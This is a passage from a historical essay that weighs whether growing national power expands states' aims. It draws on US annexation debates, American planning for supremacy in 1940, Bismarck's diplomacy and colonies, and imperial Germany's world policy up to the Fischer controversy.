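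Others think the theory is too permissive to explain much. Legro and Moravcsik, in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), point out that Zakaria has no general theory of what makes a state strong. He cites technology, ideology, institutions, parties, culture and race, so almost any reason why a government could not raise resources would support his theory. They add that one of his main causes, a legislature's control over the executive, comes from liberal theories of why democracies are peaceful.

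Sabet finds a different problem, which is that Zakaria describes economic growth as creating the need for a professional bureaucracy, and this implies that national power produced state power. If so, the quiet decades after 1865 would be a delay in the effect of national power rather than an exception to it. This version is close to the weak claim and likewise leaves the length of the delay unspecified.

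Economic historians explain the same years differently. LaFeber (2013), in *The American Search for Opportunity, 1865–1913*, traces expansion to the long depression of 1873–97, when farmers and manufacturers began looking abroad for buyers for goods they could not sell at home. On this view, industrial growth did give Americans new aims, because it created a need for foreign markets. Zakaria replies that historians have used hard times to explain both the inaction of the 1870s and the expansion of the 1890s, so the economy can hardly be the central cause. Sabet answers that the same cause can have opposite effects in different circumstances, and that Zakaria himself blames a depression for reducing earlier American interest in Cuba.

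### Refusing territory because of the people in it

Zakaria assumes that American leaders generally wanted to expand more than they could. Maass (2020), in *The Picky Eagle*, argues that they often did not want territory that was within their reach. He studied 23 decisions about annexation between 1775 and 1898 and found that leaders repeatedly turned down territory that would have been profitable, because they disliked what annexation would do to domestic politics.

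He distinguishes two domestic risks of annexation. New citizens might strengthen a rival party or region, which he calls "weakening", or they might change the country into something its leaders did not want, which he calls "worsening". Both risks are greater in a democracy, where people in annexed territory can expect to vote. Most American leaders thought Mexicans, Cubans and Filipinos were unfit for citizenship, and were also reluctant to rule them permanently as subjects. They therefore preferred sparsely populated land that white settlers could soon dominate.

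The peace with Mexico in 1848 is his clearest example. American troops held Mexico City, and some politicians wanted the whole country, but the government took the thinly populated north instead. A Kentucky newspaper described the result as "all of the territory of value we can get without taking the people".

Maass compares his explanation with the standard one, which is that states annex territory when they gain more than they lose by taking it. His explanation predicts the outcome in all 23 cases, and the standard one predicts it in 13. Most of the standard explanation's errors are cases in which the United States declined to annex territory.

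His cases also include failed attempts to draw the country into expansion. In 1839 Maine nearly started a war over its border with British New Brunswick, and Congress authorized $10 million and fifty thousand militia, partly to restrain Maine's forces. Between 1866 and 1871 Irish-American groups called the Fenians raided Canada, hoping to provoke a war with Britain. Presidents Johnson and Grant had the Fenians' weapons seized.

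The two theories offer different explanations for the failed U.S. attempt to acquire the Dominican Republic. President Grant agreed a treaty to annex it, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1870. In Zakaria's terms, Grant had wide aims but lacked the power to carry them out. Maass thinks legislators refused because they did not want Dominicans as fellow citizens, and LaFeber likewise names race and revolution as the obstacles to Grant's Caribbean plans. Whether the state had wide aims depends on whether senators count among the people who govern it. They probably should, since the Constitution requires two-thirds of them to approve a treaty. If so, much of what Zakaria calls weakness was disagreement within the government about whether to expand.

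### How well Maass's explanation holds up

Four political scientists assess Maass's book in *Roundtable 12-5 on The Picky Eagle*, which Goddard (2021) introduces. Joseph Parent thinks Maass explains the record better than Zakaria, "but not that well". He is suspicious that the theory fits every case, which he thinks makes it closer to theology. He also wants comparisons with other countries, such as Tsarist Russia, which annexed foreign peoples for centuries and then slowed down before the United States did, even though it was not a democracy.

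Dale Copeland suspects that Maass judges how serious the domestic drawbacks of an annexation were after seeing whether it happened, and he gives Hawaii as an example. Congress rejected annexation between 1893 and 1897, when opponents stressed the islands' population. In 1898 the islands still had only about 6,700 white residents and 103,000 others, yet Congress voted to annex them. Copeland attributes the change to fear that Japan would take the islands and to the European scramble for markets in East Asia.

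Maass replies that a close decision is not a random one, and he compares Hawaii with Cuba, which American forces also occupied in 1898. Cuba had 1.6 million people, and hardly anyone in Congress expected them to be displaced. Supporters of annexing Hawaii claimed that white Americans would soon replace its inhabitants, and one senator described the native Hawaiians as "a perishing people". Maass adds that his theory could have failed. It would have added nothing to the standard view if leaders had refused territory mainly because the land was worthless or too hard to conquer.

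Population helps explain why Congress treated Hawaii and Cuba differently in the same year, but not why it changed its mind about Hawaii within a year or so, because Hawaii's population had barely changed. The strategic danger had changed, or at least Americans believed it had, so defensive realism explains this case better than Zakaria's overall count would suggest.

Bartholomew Sparrow, another reviewer in Goddard's roundtable, explains the refusal to annex Cuba more generously. Many Americans sympathized with the Cuban revolt against Spain, and before the war Congress passed the Teller Amendment, which committed the United States to Cuban independence. Maass answers that racist hostility to Cubans was widespread in the debates. Either motive could lead to the same vote, so we can't tell from the outcome alone how much each mattered.

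Sparrow also thinks Maass neglects the people who resisted annexation. The war against Filipino independence forces in 1899–1902 killed about 4,000 Americans and 16,000 Filipinos, and Sparrow believes it discouraged American leaders from further conquests. Maass agrees that the war had a powerful effect. Fear of another such war, as well as a lack of desire for more territory, may therefore have helped end colonial expansion.

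### Control without annexation

Few people in Washington in 1900 expected expansion to stop. Attorney General John Griggs told the Supreme Court that the country might one day acquire Egypt, part of Central Africa or a section of China. Yet the United States added only a few small island groups, including American Samoa in 1899 and the Danish West Indies, which it bought for $25 million in 1917. By 1907 Theodore Roosevelt was calling the Philippines the "heel of Achilles" of American policy in East Asia. Kenneth Schultz, also writing in Goddard's roundtable, finds it curious that territorial growth ended just as the United States became a major power.

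The United States remained involved in its neighbours' affairs. In 1901 it made Cuba accept the Platt Amendment, which gave the United States a right to intervene on the island and required Cuba to provide land for naval bases. It began building the Panama Canal in 1904 and took over the collection of Dominican customs duties in 1905, so that foreign creditors would be paid and European powers would have no reason to send their navies. American marines occupied Nicaragua from 1912, Haiti from 1915 and the Dominican Republic from 1916.

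Schultz's general point helps explain this pattern. When a state declines to annex a place, someone else governs it, so declining is more appealing if the state has other ways to exert influence there. In the Caribbean, American leaders wanted to keep rival powers out and protect the routes to the canal. Bases, customs officers and occasional occupations served those aims without creating new citizens. To that extent, the means changed after 1898 but the aims stayed much the same.

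Earlier expansion also drew the United States into some of the interventions. LaFeber argues that the American search for economic opportunity upset the societies it reached and helped cause revolutions, including those in Central America and Mexico. The United States then sent troops to protect the interests it had acquired there. The war of 1898 similarly led to repeated interventions in Cuba, and the Panama Canal gave Washington a new reason to worry about disorder nearby.

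### Wilson's programme and the retreat from it

After taking the country into the First World War in 1917, President Woodrow Wilson proposed to change the rules by which all states dealt with each other, through open diplomacy, freer trade, national self-determination and a League of Nations that would protect its members against aggression. He asked for almost no territory, but his programme was the most revisionist in scope that an American president had put forward. He proposed it when the European powers were exhausted and in debt to the United States.

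American entry into the First World War and support for the League of Nations did not amount to a bid for military dominance. Before the Second World War, American "internationalism" meant the peaceful settlement of disputes and the growth of international law. A review of Stephen Wertheim's *Tomorrow, the World* for the Society for U.S. Intellectual History reports that he sees the League as an expression of this tradition. He also argues that the United States entered the First World War because Germany had attacked its rights and citizens, and that the League's American supporters did not expect to station troops permanently in Europe or Asia.

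The Senate vote that kept the United States out of the League is a poor measure of what American leaders wanted, because most senators were willing to join on some terms. In March 1920, 49 senators supported the peace treaty with reservations that limited American obligations, and 35 opposed it, leaving it seven votes short of two-thirds. Many of the 35 were Democrats who followed Wilson in refusing the reservations. The reservations came from Henry Cabot Lodge, who in 1895 had boasted of an American record of conquest "unequalled by any people in the 19th century". Lodge still supported American power, but he did not want other governments to have a say in when the country used it.

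Deadlock is a weaker explanation for American restraint in the following years. In 1922 the United States agreed by treaty to limit its battle fleet to the size of Britain's, though it could have afforded a larger one. It helped rebuild Europe mainly through private loans, such as those that supported German reparations payments after 1924. The marines left the Dominican Republic in 1924, Nicaragua in 1933 and Haiti in 1934. In 1934 the United States also set a date for Philippine independence and gave up its right to intervene in Cuba. Congress then passed neutrality laws to keep the country out of another war.

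The Depression explains some of this retreat, but the naval treaty and the first withdrawal came during a boom. For a decade, a very strong state reduced its commitments when it could easily have added to them. This counts against the strong claim, though it fits Legro's account of the same years.

### The choice of supremacy in 1940

Wertheim argues in *Tomorrow, the World* (2020) that American leaders did not seek military supremacy until Germany conquered France in the early summer of 1940. His main evidence comes from the War and Peace Studies project, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a private foreign-policy body, set up with the State Department after war broke out in Europe in 1939. The planners had expected a long stalemate like that of the First World War. After France fell, they began working out how much of the world the United States could defend if Germany controlled Europe.

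*Roundtable XXIII-20* (Thompson, Falcone and colleagues, 2022) traces how the planners' thinking changed. They first considered a "quarter-sphere" centred on North America. When Britain kept fighting, they added the British Empire, East Asia and the rest of the western hemisphere. In October 1940 one memorandum called for "military and economic supremacy for the United States within the non-German world". During 1941 the planners imagined a world order run jointly with Britain, but they doubted that the American public would accept it. In Wertheim's account, this doubt led them to a wider organization, which became the United Nations and would make American power legitimate without putting it under international control.

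If Wertheim is right, supremacy was a new aim, not an old one that American leaders had lacked the means to pursue. The country had been rich enough for decades, and its leaders had openly rejected military commitments in Europe and Asia. When the aim changed, the relative power of the United States had, if anything, fallen, because Germany had just become much stronger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, takes a similar view in *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* (2020), which describes the French collapse as a freak accident that created a serious threat to a country that had long faced none.

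Power still mattered because it limited how large the new aim could be. The planners based their area on what the United States could hope to hold, and enlarged it when British resistance made more seem possible. A small country that felt equally threatened would have looked for a protector. Threat explains the timing of the decision much better than power does, but only a very powerful state could have responded by planning to lead most of the world.

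The reviewers in Thompson and colleagues' roundtable question whether the break was so sharp. Peter Slezkine notes that the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan called for an end to "isolation" in 1894, and several others point out that the United States used force overseas in 1898 and 1917. Michael Falcone says Wertheim sets a high bar for what counts as seeking dominance before 1940. Wertheim replies that none of those earlier actions broke with the principle of staying out of power politics on other continents.

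William Hitchcock asks a more damaging question about whether the planners influenced anyone. President Roosevelt and his officials ran the war, but they appear only briefly in Wertheim's account. Wertheim answers that he was explaining plans for the peace, which he thinks the study groups did influence, and that the groups' views represented wider opinion. His evidence is better for what the foreign-policy elite came to believe than for why the government acted as it did.

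The government's own actions do point the same way. In September 1940 it gave Britain fifty old destroyers in return for 99-year leases on bases from Newfoundland to the Caribbean. In 1944 it led the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where voting power depended largely on members' financial contributions. In July 1945 the Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2. The Charter gave the United States a veto in the Security Council, which answered much of Lodge's old objection to letting others decide when the country would fight.

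By 1945 American leaders wanted to shape the security and finances of regions that Seward had never thought of controlling, so their aims had grown as well as changed in kind. Counting annexations would miss this growth, because annexations peaked in 1898. The leaders had not yet decided to keep large forces in those regions. The United States demobilized quickly after the war, and Wertheim accepts that its long-term military presence around the world dates from the early Cold War.

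## Germany under Bismarck, 1871–1890

Between 1864 and 1871 Prussia defeated Denmark, Austria and France and united most of the German states in an empire under its own king. Over the next two decades Germany's power grew quickly, but it took no more land in Europe, and its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, said it wanted none. If he meant this, Germany's territorial aims there did not grow with its power.

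### What Bismarck meant by "satiated"

Bismarck made the claim most famously in the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 11 January 1887. According to a condensed report in the next day's Hallische Zeitung, he said Germany had no warlike needs and was, so to speak, a "saturated" state. English writers usually translate the word as "satiated". According to a biography excerpted by the e-book service Skoobe, he credited the expression to Metternich, the Austrian statesman who had defended the European settlement of 1815.

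Germany was a satiated state, meaning that it had what it wanted and intended to keep it. Bismarck told the Reichstag that his government had met every French wish except the return of Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had annexed in 1871. He also said that Germany did not care who ruled Bulgaria, then the subject of a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Russia.

He had reason to sound peaceful, since he was asking for a larger army and did not want to alarm other governments. A private memorandum from ten years earlier is therefore better evidence. Bismarck dictated it to his son Herbert in Kissingen on 15 June 1877, while Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire.

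The memorandum opens with Bismarck's reply to a French newspaper, which had said he suffered from a "cauchemar des coalitions", a nightmare of coalitions. He wrote that a German minister would have good reason for this fear for a long time, perhaps always. He feared that Britain and France might combine with Austria against Germany, and that an alliance of Russia, Austria and France might be even more dangerous.

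His remedy was to turn the other powers' ambitions away from Germany. If Britain took Egypt and Russia secured the Black Sea, both would have reason to preserve the new arrangement, but they would remain rivals and so be unlikely to join forces against Germany. Egypt would also divide Britain from France. Russia and Austria would compete in the east, where Russia would need German support to hold its position. Bismarck wrote that he wanted, rather than territory, a situation in which every power except France needed Germany and their relations with one another kept them from combining against it.

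Bismarck was content with Germany's borders, but he was willing to see Britain and Russia satisfied at the expense of the Ottoman Empire, and he wanted to influence how all the great powers dealt with one another. A state can therefore be content with its territory and still have very wide diplomatic aims.

Foreign observers had no access to the memorandum, and some of them badly misjudged Bismarck. That same month, the German ambassador in London reported a rumour that Germany would let Britain have Egypt if Britain let it take the Netherlands. Queen Victoria believed the rumour until her ambassador in Berlin persuaded her otherwise.

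### Growing power

Germany's industry grew much faster than its population or its army.

| | Early 1870s | Late 1880s or 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| German population | 41 million (1871) | 49 million (1890) |
| French population | 36 million (1872) | 38 million (1891) |
| German coal and lignite output | 38 million tonnes (1871) | 89 million tonnes (1890) |
| German pig iron output | 1.6 million tonnes (1871) | 4.7 million tonnes (1890) |
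| German peacetime army | 402,000 (law of 1874) | 468,000 (law of 1887) |

Germany's pig iron output almost tripled, while its peacetime army grew by about a sixth and stayed at roughly 1 percent of the population. According to the biography on Skoobe, Russia had nearly 550,000 soldiers in peacetime when Bismarck introduced the 1887 bill, and a new French law would put more than 500,000 men under arms. Germany's resources for war were growing relative to its neighbours', but its peacetime army was not.

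The government needed the Reichstag's consent to set the size of its army, and in January 1887 Bismarck dissolved parliament when it would not fix the army's new size for seven years. Zakaria's distinction between national power and state power therefore applies to Germany too, although a stronger government might have raised a larger army without wanting more land.

Bismarck also played down Germany's advantage. The Spectator reported him as calling France "as powerful as we" and warning that a victorious France would break up the empire. He was trying to win votes for the bill, so these remarks may not show what he believed about the balance of power.

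### Alliances to keep what Germany had

Bismarck built his alliance system in stages. The Dual Alliance of 1879 committed Germany and Austria-Hungary to help each other if Russia attacked either. In 1881 the two powers and Russia formed the Three Emperors' Alliance, in which each promised to stay neutral if another was at war with a fourth great power. Italy joined Germany and Austria-Hungary in the Triple Alliance of 1882, which protected Germany and Italy against a French attack.

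The Three Emperors' Alliance broke down over Bulgaria and lapsed in 1887. Bismarck replaced its most valuable part with the secret Reinsurance Treaty, signed with Russia on 18 June 1887. Each side promised to stay neutral if the other fought a third great power, unless Germany attacked France or Russia attacked Austria-Hungary.

These treaties carried out much of the Kissingen plan. In the Reinsurance Treaty, Germany recognized Russia's claim to the leading influence in Bulgaria and promised diplomatic support at the Straits, the passage between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The same year, Bismarck encouraged Britain, Italy and Austria-Hungary to agree to resist Russian expansion in that region. He thus helped both sides of a rivalry that he wanted to continue without war.

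Most of the promises would have been useless to Germany if it started a war. The exception was the neutrality clause of 1881, which applied no matter who attacked. For six years, Germany had a Russian promise to stay out of a war with France even if Germany began it. Bismarck did not use this opportunity. The Tsar might have broken his word, which made the opportunity less attractive, but a government that was only waiting for a chance to attack France would have been tempted.

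### Alsace-Lorraine and the war scare of 1875

Germany took Alsace-Lorraine before Bismarck declared the country satiated, so the annexation is consistent with his declaration, but it shows how much Germany had to take before he was content. The Hallische Zeitung reported him saying that the negotiators in 1871 had to choose between the fortresses of Belfort and Metz, and that they kept Metz because it was worth an army of 100,000 men.

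The annexation of Alsace-Lorraine also made France a lasting enemy. Bismarck protected the new territory with treaties and soldiers, so defending it did not draw Germany into taking more land.

The war scare of 1875 is harder to reconcile with Bismarck's later claims to want peace. In March France passed a law that enlarged its army. In April a Berlin newspaper, Die Post, asked whether war was in sight, and a senior German diplomat told the French ambassador that some people thought a preventive war justified. Britain and Russia then urged Germany to show restraint, and Bismarck denied that he wanted a war.

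Many historians think that in the war scare of 1875 Bismarck was trying to frighten France out of rearming. If so, he still aimed to keep what Germany had won, but was willing to threaten war to do it. In *Prolog zur Krieg-in-Sicht-Krise*, the historian Baumgart examines an earlier quarrel, in the winter of 1873–74, when Bismarck accused France and Belgium of letting their bishops interfere in his conflict with the Catholic Church. Baumgart concludes that Bismarck stirred up that crisis to get rid of the German ambassador in Paris, Count Arnim, whom he saw as a possible successor, and suggests that a similar motive may explain the 1875 scare.

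Bismarck's later conduct is better evidence that he did not want another war. In the winter of 1887–88 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, and his deputy Alfred von Waldersee favoured an early war with Russia, but Bismarck refused. He gave his public reasons in a speech on 6 February 1888, published in translation by German History in Documents and Images as *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World!* He said that if Germany attacked, public feeling would favour its opponents and its own people would fight with less enthusiasm. He also said that a war that seemed certain might never come.

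### The colonies of 1884–85

In little more than a year, Germany claimed South-West Africa, Togo, Cameroon, East Africa and part of New Guinea. Germany's colonies eventually covered almost five times the area of Germany. Judged by the number of annexations, Bismarck would be one of the great expansionists of his time.

Bismarck's acquisition of colonies is very odd given what he said before and after it. Baumgart's *Bismarcks Kolonialpolitik* collects many of these statements. In 1871, when someone suggested taking French possessions in Indochina as part of the peace settlement, Bismarck compared colonies to the sable furs of Polish nobles who had no shirts. In 1881 he told a member of the Reichstag that Germany would have no colonial policy as long as he was chancellor, because its weak navy could not stop France from seizing distant colonies in a war.

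Bismarck lost interest in the colonies again within about a year of acquiring them. In the autumn of 1885 he refused to support an expedition in West Africa because he wanted to avoid another quarrel with Britain. In 1886 he asked who was supposed to drink all the coffee that East Africa could grow. He later offered the colonies to the Italian prime minister and tried to hand their administration to the city of Hamburg. In 1888 he told an explorer, "my map of Africa lies in Europe."

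Bismarck had dismissed colonies in private, even when a defeated France might have handed them over, so he was almost certainly not hiding a desire for them or waiting until Germany was strong enough to get them. Historians still disagree about why he changed course in 1884.

The simplest explanation for Bismarck's acquisition of colonies is pressure from merchants and adventurers. Adolf Lüderitz, a Bremen merchant, bought land on the coast of South-West Africa in 1883 and asked for German protection. Carl Peters, who founded the Society for German Colonization in March 1884, returned from East Africa with treaties signed by local rulers. *German History in Documents and Images* says Bismarck gave way as lobby groups grew louder, and it names Peters's society and the German Colonial Society. But the German Colonial Society was founded in 1887, after Germany had acquired most of its colonies.

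Private initiative explains where Germany took land better than it explains why Bismarck approved, since he had turned down similar requests before. It explains more about how the government was then drawn into the colonies. Bismarck had hoped that chartered companies would run them at their own expense, but the plan soon failed. When people on the East African coast rose against Peters's company in 1888, the German government sent an expedition to suppress them.

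In *Bismarck's Imperialism 1862-1890*, the historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler emphasizes domestic politics. He argues that rapid but uneven industrial growth threatened the existing social order. Germany had industrial depressions in 1873–79 and 1882–86, and its rulers hoped overseas markets would steady the economy. They also hoped success abroad would win elections and distract people from demands for democracy and workers' rights. Wehler calls this "social imperialism".

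The dates partly support him, because Germany acquired the colonies during a depression and before the Reichstag election of October 1884. If he is right, industrial growth strengthened Germany and also gave its leaders a reason to expand. But the depression and the political tensions outlasted Bismarck's interest in colonies. The colonies also did little for the economy. According to Baumgart, they took less than 1 percent of German exports between 1900 and 1914 and had received only about 2 percent of German foreign investment by 1913. Bismarck could not have known these figures, but he had long predicted that colonies would cost more than they earned.

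A. J. P. Taylor argued instead that Bismarck picked a colonial quarrel with Britain to move closer to France and distract the French from Alsace-Lorraine. Britain had occupied Egypt in 1882, which angered France and left the British in need of German support. Bismarck repeatedly used this weakness. In the winter of 1884–85 he held a conference on the Congo in Berlin, where Germany and France worked together.

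Taylor's explanation fits the timing well. Jules Ferry, the French prime minister who had cooperated with Bismarck, fell from power in March 1885, and Bismarck's enthusiasm for colonies soon faded. The policy Taylor describes also resembles the Kissingen plan, which used disputes outside Europe to make Germany safer within it. But if Bismarck wanted colonies only to start a quarrel, he could have started one over something cheaper to maintain.

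Baumgart prefers an explanation that Erich Eyck, a biographer of Bismarck, suggested earlier. Emperor Wilhelm I was 86 at the start of 1884 and had repeated fainting fits. His heir, Crown Prince Friedrich, was a liberal with a British wife, and Bismarck feared that Friedrich would appoint a government like that of William Gladstone, the British Liberal prime minister. A bitter colonial dispute would make it hard for Friedrich to side with Britain.

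This would explain why Bismarck encouraged a press campaign against Britain as well as taking land. It does not easily explain why the episode ended when it did, because Wilhelm lived until 1888 and Bismarck was already avoiding colonial disputes with Britain in 1885. One possible answer is that, by Bismarck's own account, the Crown Prince agreed in 1885 to keep him in office.

Taylor's account best explains both the start and the end of the episode, though an approaching election may have made the same policy more attractive. None of the main explanations requires Bismarck to have wanted colonies for their own sake. Germany's power still mattered, because a weaker state could not have challenged Britain so openly. Its growing power made it easy for Bismarck to pursue other aims by taking land he did not much want.

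### Contentment, fear or one man's judgement

Bismarck denied that fear explained his restraint, saying in his 1888 speech that "the consciousness of our strength" made Germany peaceful. But in the same speech he told the Reichstag that Germany could be attacked on at least three fronts and faced a greater danger from coalitions than any other nation. He expressed this fear even more clearly in the Kissingen memorandum, which he dictated with no foreign audience to impress.

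Some of Bismarck's choices suggest that he was content with what Germany had. He turned down the chance to take Indochina from a defeated France because he saw no use for it, although taking it would probably not have provoked a coalition. He also made no attempt to annex the German-speaking parts of Austria, although many nationalists thought Germany incomplete without them. But fear of a coalition would also have been a reason not to annex them, so his restraint there does not show which motive mattered more.

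A state that holds back because it is content can keep doing so when the balance of power changes, but only if each new generation is satisfied with what the last one won. Germans who grew up after 1871 had no memory of a divided country and could take unification for granted. As their industry caught up with Britain's, they could begin to compare Germany's share of the world with Britain's.

Fear restrains a state only while expansion looks likely to unite others against it, so defensive realists would expect Germany's restraint to last as long as that danger did. Restraint could weaken if Germany became strong enough to defeat any coalition, or if a hostile coalition formed anyway and restraint seemed to have gained nothing. A hostile coalition was already becoming more likely in 1887, when Bismarck stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. Russia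 then turned to French lenders, which helped bring together the two powers he most wanted to keep apart.

The evidence that Germany's restraint depended on Bismarck's own judgement comes mainly from the people he overruled. Moltke and Waldersee knew the same military facts as he did and wanted war, and the colonial lobby wanted to keep expanding after he wanted to stop. His policy depended on the emperor's confidence, and Wilhelm I usually followed his advice. Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in June 1888, dismissed him in March 1890. The new government let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse that June, although Russia wanted to renew it, and by 1894 France and Russia were allies.

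Germany adopted a "world policy" only in 1897, seven years after Bismarck left office. In July 1890 his successors gave up claims in East Africa in exchange for the North Sea island of Heligoland, in a treaty that Baumgart says Bismarck had prepared. The delay makes it unlikely that Bismarck alone had been holding back a government eager to expand. But he had based Germany's safety on a set of partly contradictory promises, and his successors thought them too complicated to keep.

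Bismarck's territorial aims did not expand during nineteen years of growing German power, which counts against the strong claim. Defenders of the weak claim can point to what came after 1890, but they would have to show that Germany's growing power changed its aims, since its leaders had changed too.

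## Imperial Germany's world policy and war aims, 1890–1918

In 1897 Germany began to demand things that Bismarck had thought had little value. Emperor Wilhelm II put Bernhard von Bülow in charge of foreign affairs and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz in charge of the navy office, and contemporaries called the new course *Weltpolitik*, or world policy. In 1918, near the end of the First World War, Germany briefly dominated eastern Europe from the Baltic to the Black Sea. This appears to be among the strongest cases for the claim that states want more as they grow stronger, but historians still disagree about what German leaders wanted and when they began to want it.

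### A place in the sun

Bülow introduced the new policy to the Reichstag in December 1897, soon after German cruisers had seized the Chinese port of Kiaochow in response to the murder of German missionaries. He said the days were over when Germans left the earth to one neighbour and the sea to another and kept only the sky for themselves. Germany did not want to put anyone in the shade, he said, but "we also demand our place in the sun" (*Bernhard von Bülow on Germany's "Place in the Sun" (1897)*). He promised to respect other powers' interests in China and named no territory that Germany wanted beyond Kiaochow.

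Bülow linked these demands directly to Germany's growth. In *Bernhard von Bülow's "Dynamic" Foreign Policy (1899)*, he told the deputies that a nation that would soon number sixty million and traded in every direction could not survive without a strong navy and army, and that in the coming century it would be "either a hammer or an anvil". In *Speech to the North German Regatta Association, 1901*, Emperor Wilhelm II said that Germany had conquered its place in the sun and that he now had to keep it.

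The historian David Kaiser, in *David Kaiser on the aims of German expansionism*, thinks Bülow's aims were limited. He finds no evidence that Bülow sought a diplomatic or military victory over Britain, or wanted the British Empire to shrink. Bülow's main worry was that other states would divide up the world's weaker empires without Germany. Wanting a share was a new aim compared with the 1870s, when Bismarck had privately turned down French colonies. But the aim was so vague that nobody could say what would satisfy it. Alfred von Waldersee, the general who had wanted war with Russia in 1887, complained in 1900 that he was supposed to support world policy but did not know what it was.

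### A fleet to deter Britain

Germany was a minor naval power when Tirpitz took office. A British book from the period, available on Project Gutenberg, lists 54 British battleships of all classes at about that time, 29 French, 15 Russian and 14 German. Only four of the German ships were modern. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships within six years, and the law of 1900 doubled this to 38.

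The laws also fixed the age at which the navy would replace each ship, so the Reichstag could not easily refuse the money later. Bismarck had to fight an election over the size of the army in 1887. Tirpitz turned national wealth into armed force on terms that future parliaments would find hard to change, which is what Zakaria means by a growth in state power.

Tirpitz thought Germany could deter Britain from war with a fleet smaller than Britain's. In the memorandum published with the 1900 bill, his office argued that even if Britain defeated a strong German fleet, it would lose so many ships that it could no longer protect its position in the world. On the older fleet figures, for example, if Britain had sunk every German ship but lost 15 of its own, it would have had 39 left, against 44 for France and Russia together.

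*The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memorandum from the same office in German History in Documents and Images, estimated that the new law would raise the German battle fleet from one-third of the strength of Britain's to two-thirds. Officials expected Britain to fall behind because it had many old ships to replace and trouble finding sailors. They also pointed out that Britain had no army able to protect the country if its home fleet lost.

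Both main assumptions failed. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1905, so Britain had much less to fear from a third power even if it lost many ships defeating Germany. Britain also outbuilt Germany in the new "dreadnought" battleships. According to *The Making of a Naval Race*, part of an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, German shipbuilding became a primary concern in British naval decisions only after these events. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, blamed Britain for the hostility, claiming it had been ready to strike Germany in 1904–05 while it could do so without risk. He was defending his own failed policy, but a rising state that builds a deterrent does pass through a period in which others could still destroy it with few losses.

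Tirpitz was aware of that danger from the start, and some of his conduct looks like concealment. In an 1896 letter, published by German History in Documents and Images, he proposed that Germany "retract our claws" and spend twelve years building a modern fleet. Early in 1899 he assured a Reichstag committee that nobody intended to introduce another navy bill, but the government announced one before the year ended. An anonymous article on Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reports that he also hid from the deputies a longer plan for 60 large ships. The article is weak evidence, though the false assurance of 1899 makes its claim easier to believe.

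These examples show that Tirpitz hid how large a fleet he wanted, but they leave open what he wanted it for. Ganz, in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy*, regards it as a moot point whether Tirpitz built the fleet to deter Britain or eventually to fight it. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives a third purpose, to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world empire. Some scholars therefore see the fleet as a bid for status.

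### Morocco and the meagre gains

Germany twice challenged France over Morocco. In March 1905, while France's ally Russia was losing its war with Japan, Wilhelm landed at Tangier and declared his support for the Sultan's independence. Bülow hoped to show the French that Britain would not help them. Germany demanded a conference, but when it met at Algeciras in 1906, Austria-Hungary was the only great power to take Germany's side, and the crisis brought Britain and France closer together.

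In July 1911, after French troops had marched to Fez, Germany sent the gunboat *Panther* to Agadir. The foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, then asked for all of the French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco. Britain publicly backed France, and in November Germany settled for part of the Congo, much of it swamp and forest. In both crises German leaders were less interested in Morocco than in splitting their opponents or gaining compensation for stepping aside, so an observer who took their demands literally would have misread their aims.

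By 1914 world policy had brought Germany a lease on Kiaochow, several Pacific island groups bought from Spain, part of Samoa and a strip of the Congo. German companies had also won the right to build a railway across the Ottoman Empire towards Baghdad. The colonies acquired under Bismarck covered roughly ten times as much land as these new territories. His successors wanted more than he had wanted, but their opponents were now working together.

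### Fischer's case against the German leadership

In 1961 the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer published *Griff nach der Weltmacht*, translated as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. Until then, historians generally held that many governments shared responsibility for the war, according to *Russia's War Aims* (Schimmelpenninck van der Oye, 2017). Fischer argued that in July 1914 German leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia and knowingly risked a war with Russia and France. He claimed that they did this to make Germany a world power, and that they kept much the same aims until 1918.

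Fischer went further in *Krieg der Illusionen* (1969), where he argued that German leaders had been preparing since late 1912 for a war they meant to start. Kaiser stresses in *Germany and the Origins of the First World War* that Fischer also traced this policy to Germany's domestic political, economic and social structure. Many German readers were most disturbed by the suggestion that the aims of 1914 led on to Hitler's.

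The most famous document Fischer cited was the September Programme, a memorandum from the office of the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. *The September Memorandum (September 9, 1914)* (Bethmann Hollweg, 1914) proposed to annex the French iron-ore basin of Briey and to make France pay so much that it could not rearm for 18 to 20 years. Belgium would lose Liège and become a "vassal state", and Luxembourg would join the German Empire. A customs association would include France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Austria-Hungary and Poland, whose members would appear equal but be under German leadership.

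The memorandum is strong evidence of what the chancellor was ready to consider in the sixth week of the war, when he expected to win. It is much weaker evidence of why Germany went to war, because nobody has found a comparable programme from before August 1914. It also put off all decisions about Russia and the colonies, which would be odd omissions from a settled plan for world power. 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions* describes it as a hypothetical outline for officials drafting the economic terms of a peace that the chancellor thought was near. He hoped a customs union would let Germany control its neighbours without the large annexations that the emperor and the generals wanted. The union made little economic sense, since Austria-Hungary accounted for only 4 percent of Germany's foreign trade.

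Fischer relied on a meeting of 8 December 1912 to show that the aims came before the war. The German ambassador in London had just reported that Britain would not stand aside if Germany attacked France. Wilhelm then summoned his military and naval chiefs but not Bethmann Hollweg, who sarcastically called the meeting a "war council". Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better. Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months, until the navy had finished widening the Kiel Canal.

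War began about eighteen months later, weeks after the canal reopened. But Admiral Müller, who attended the meeting, wrote in his diary that it had produced almost nothing, and the government made few of the economic preparations one would expect before a war planned for 1914. The meeting shows that the generals would have welcomed a war, but not that the government had decided to start one.

### Other explanations of 1914

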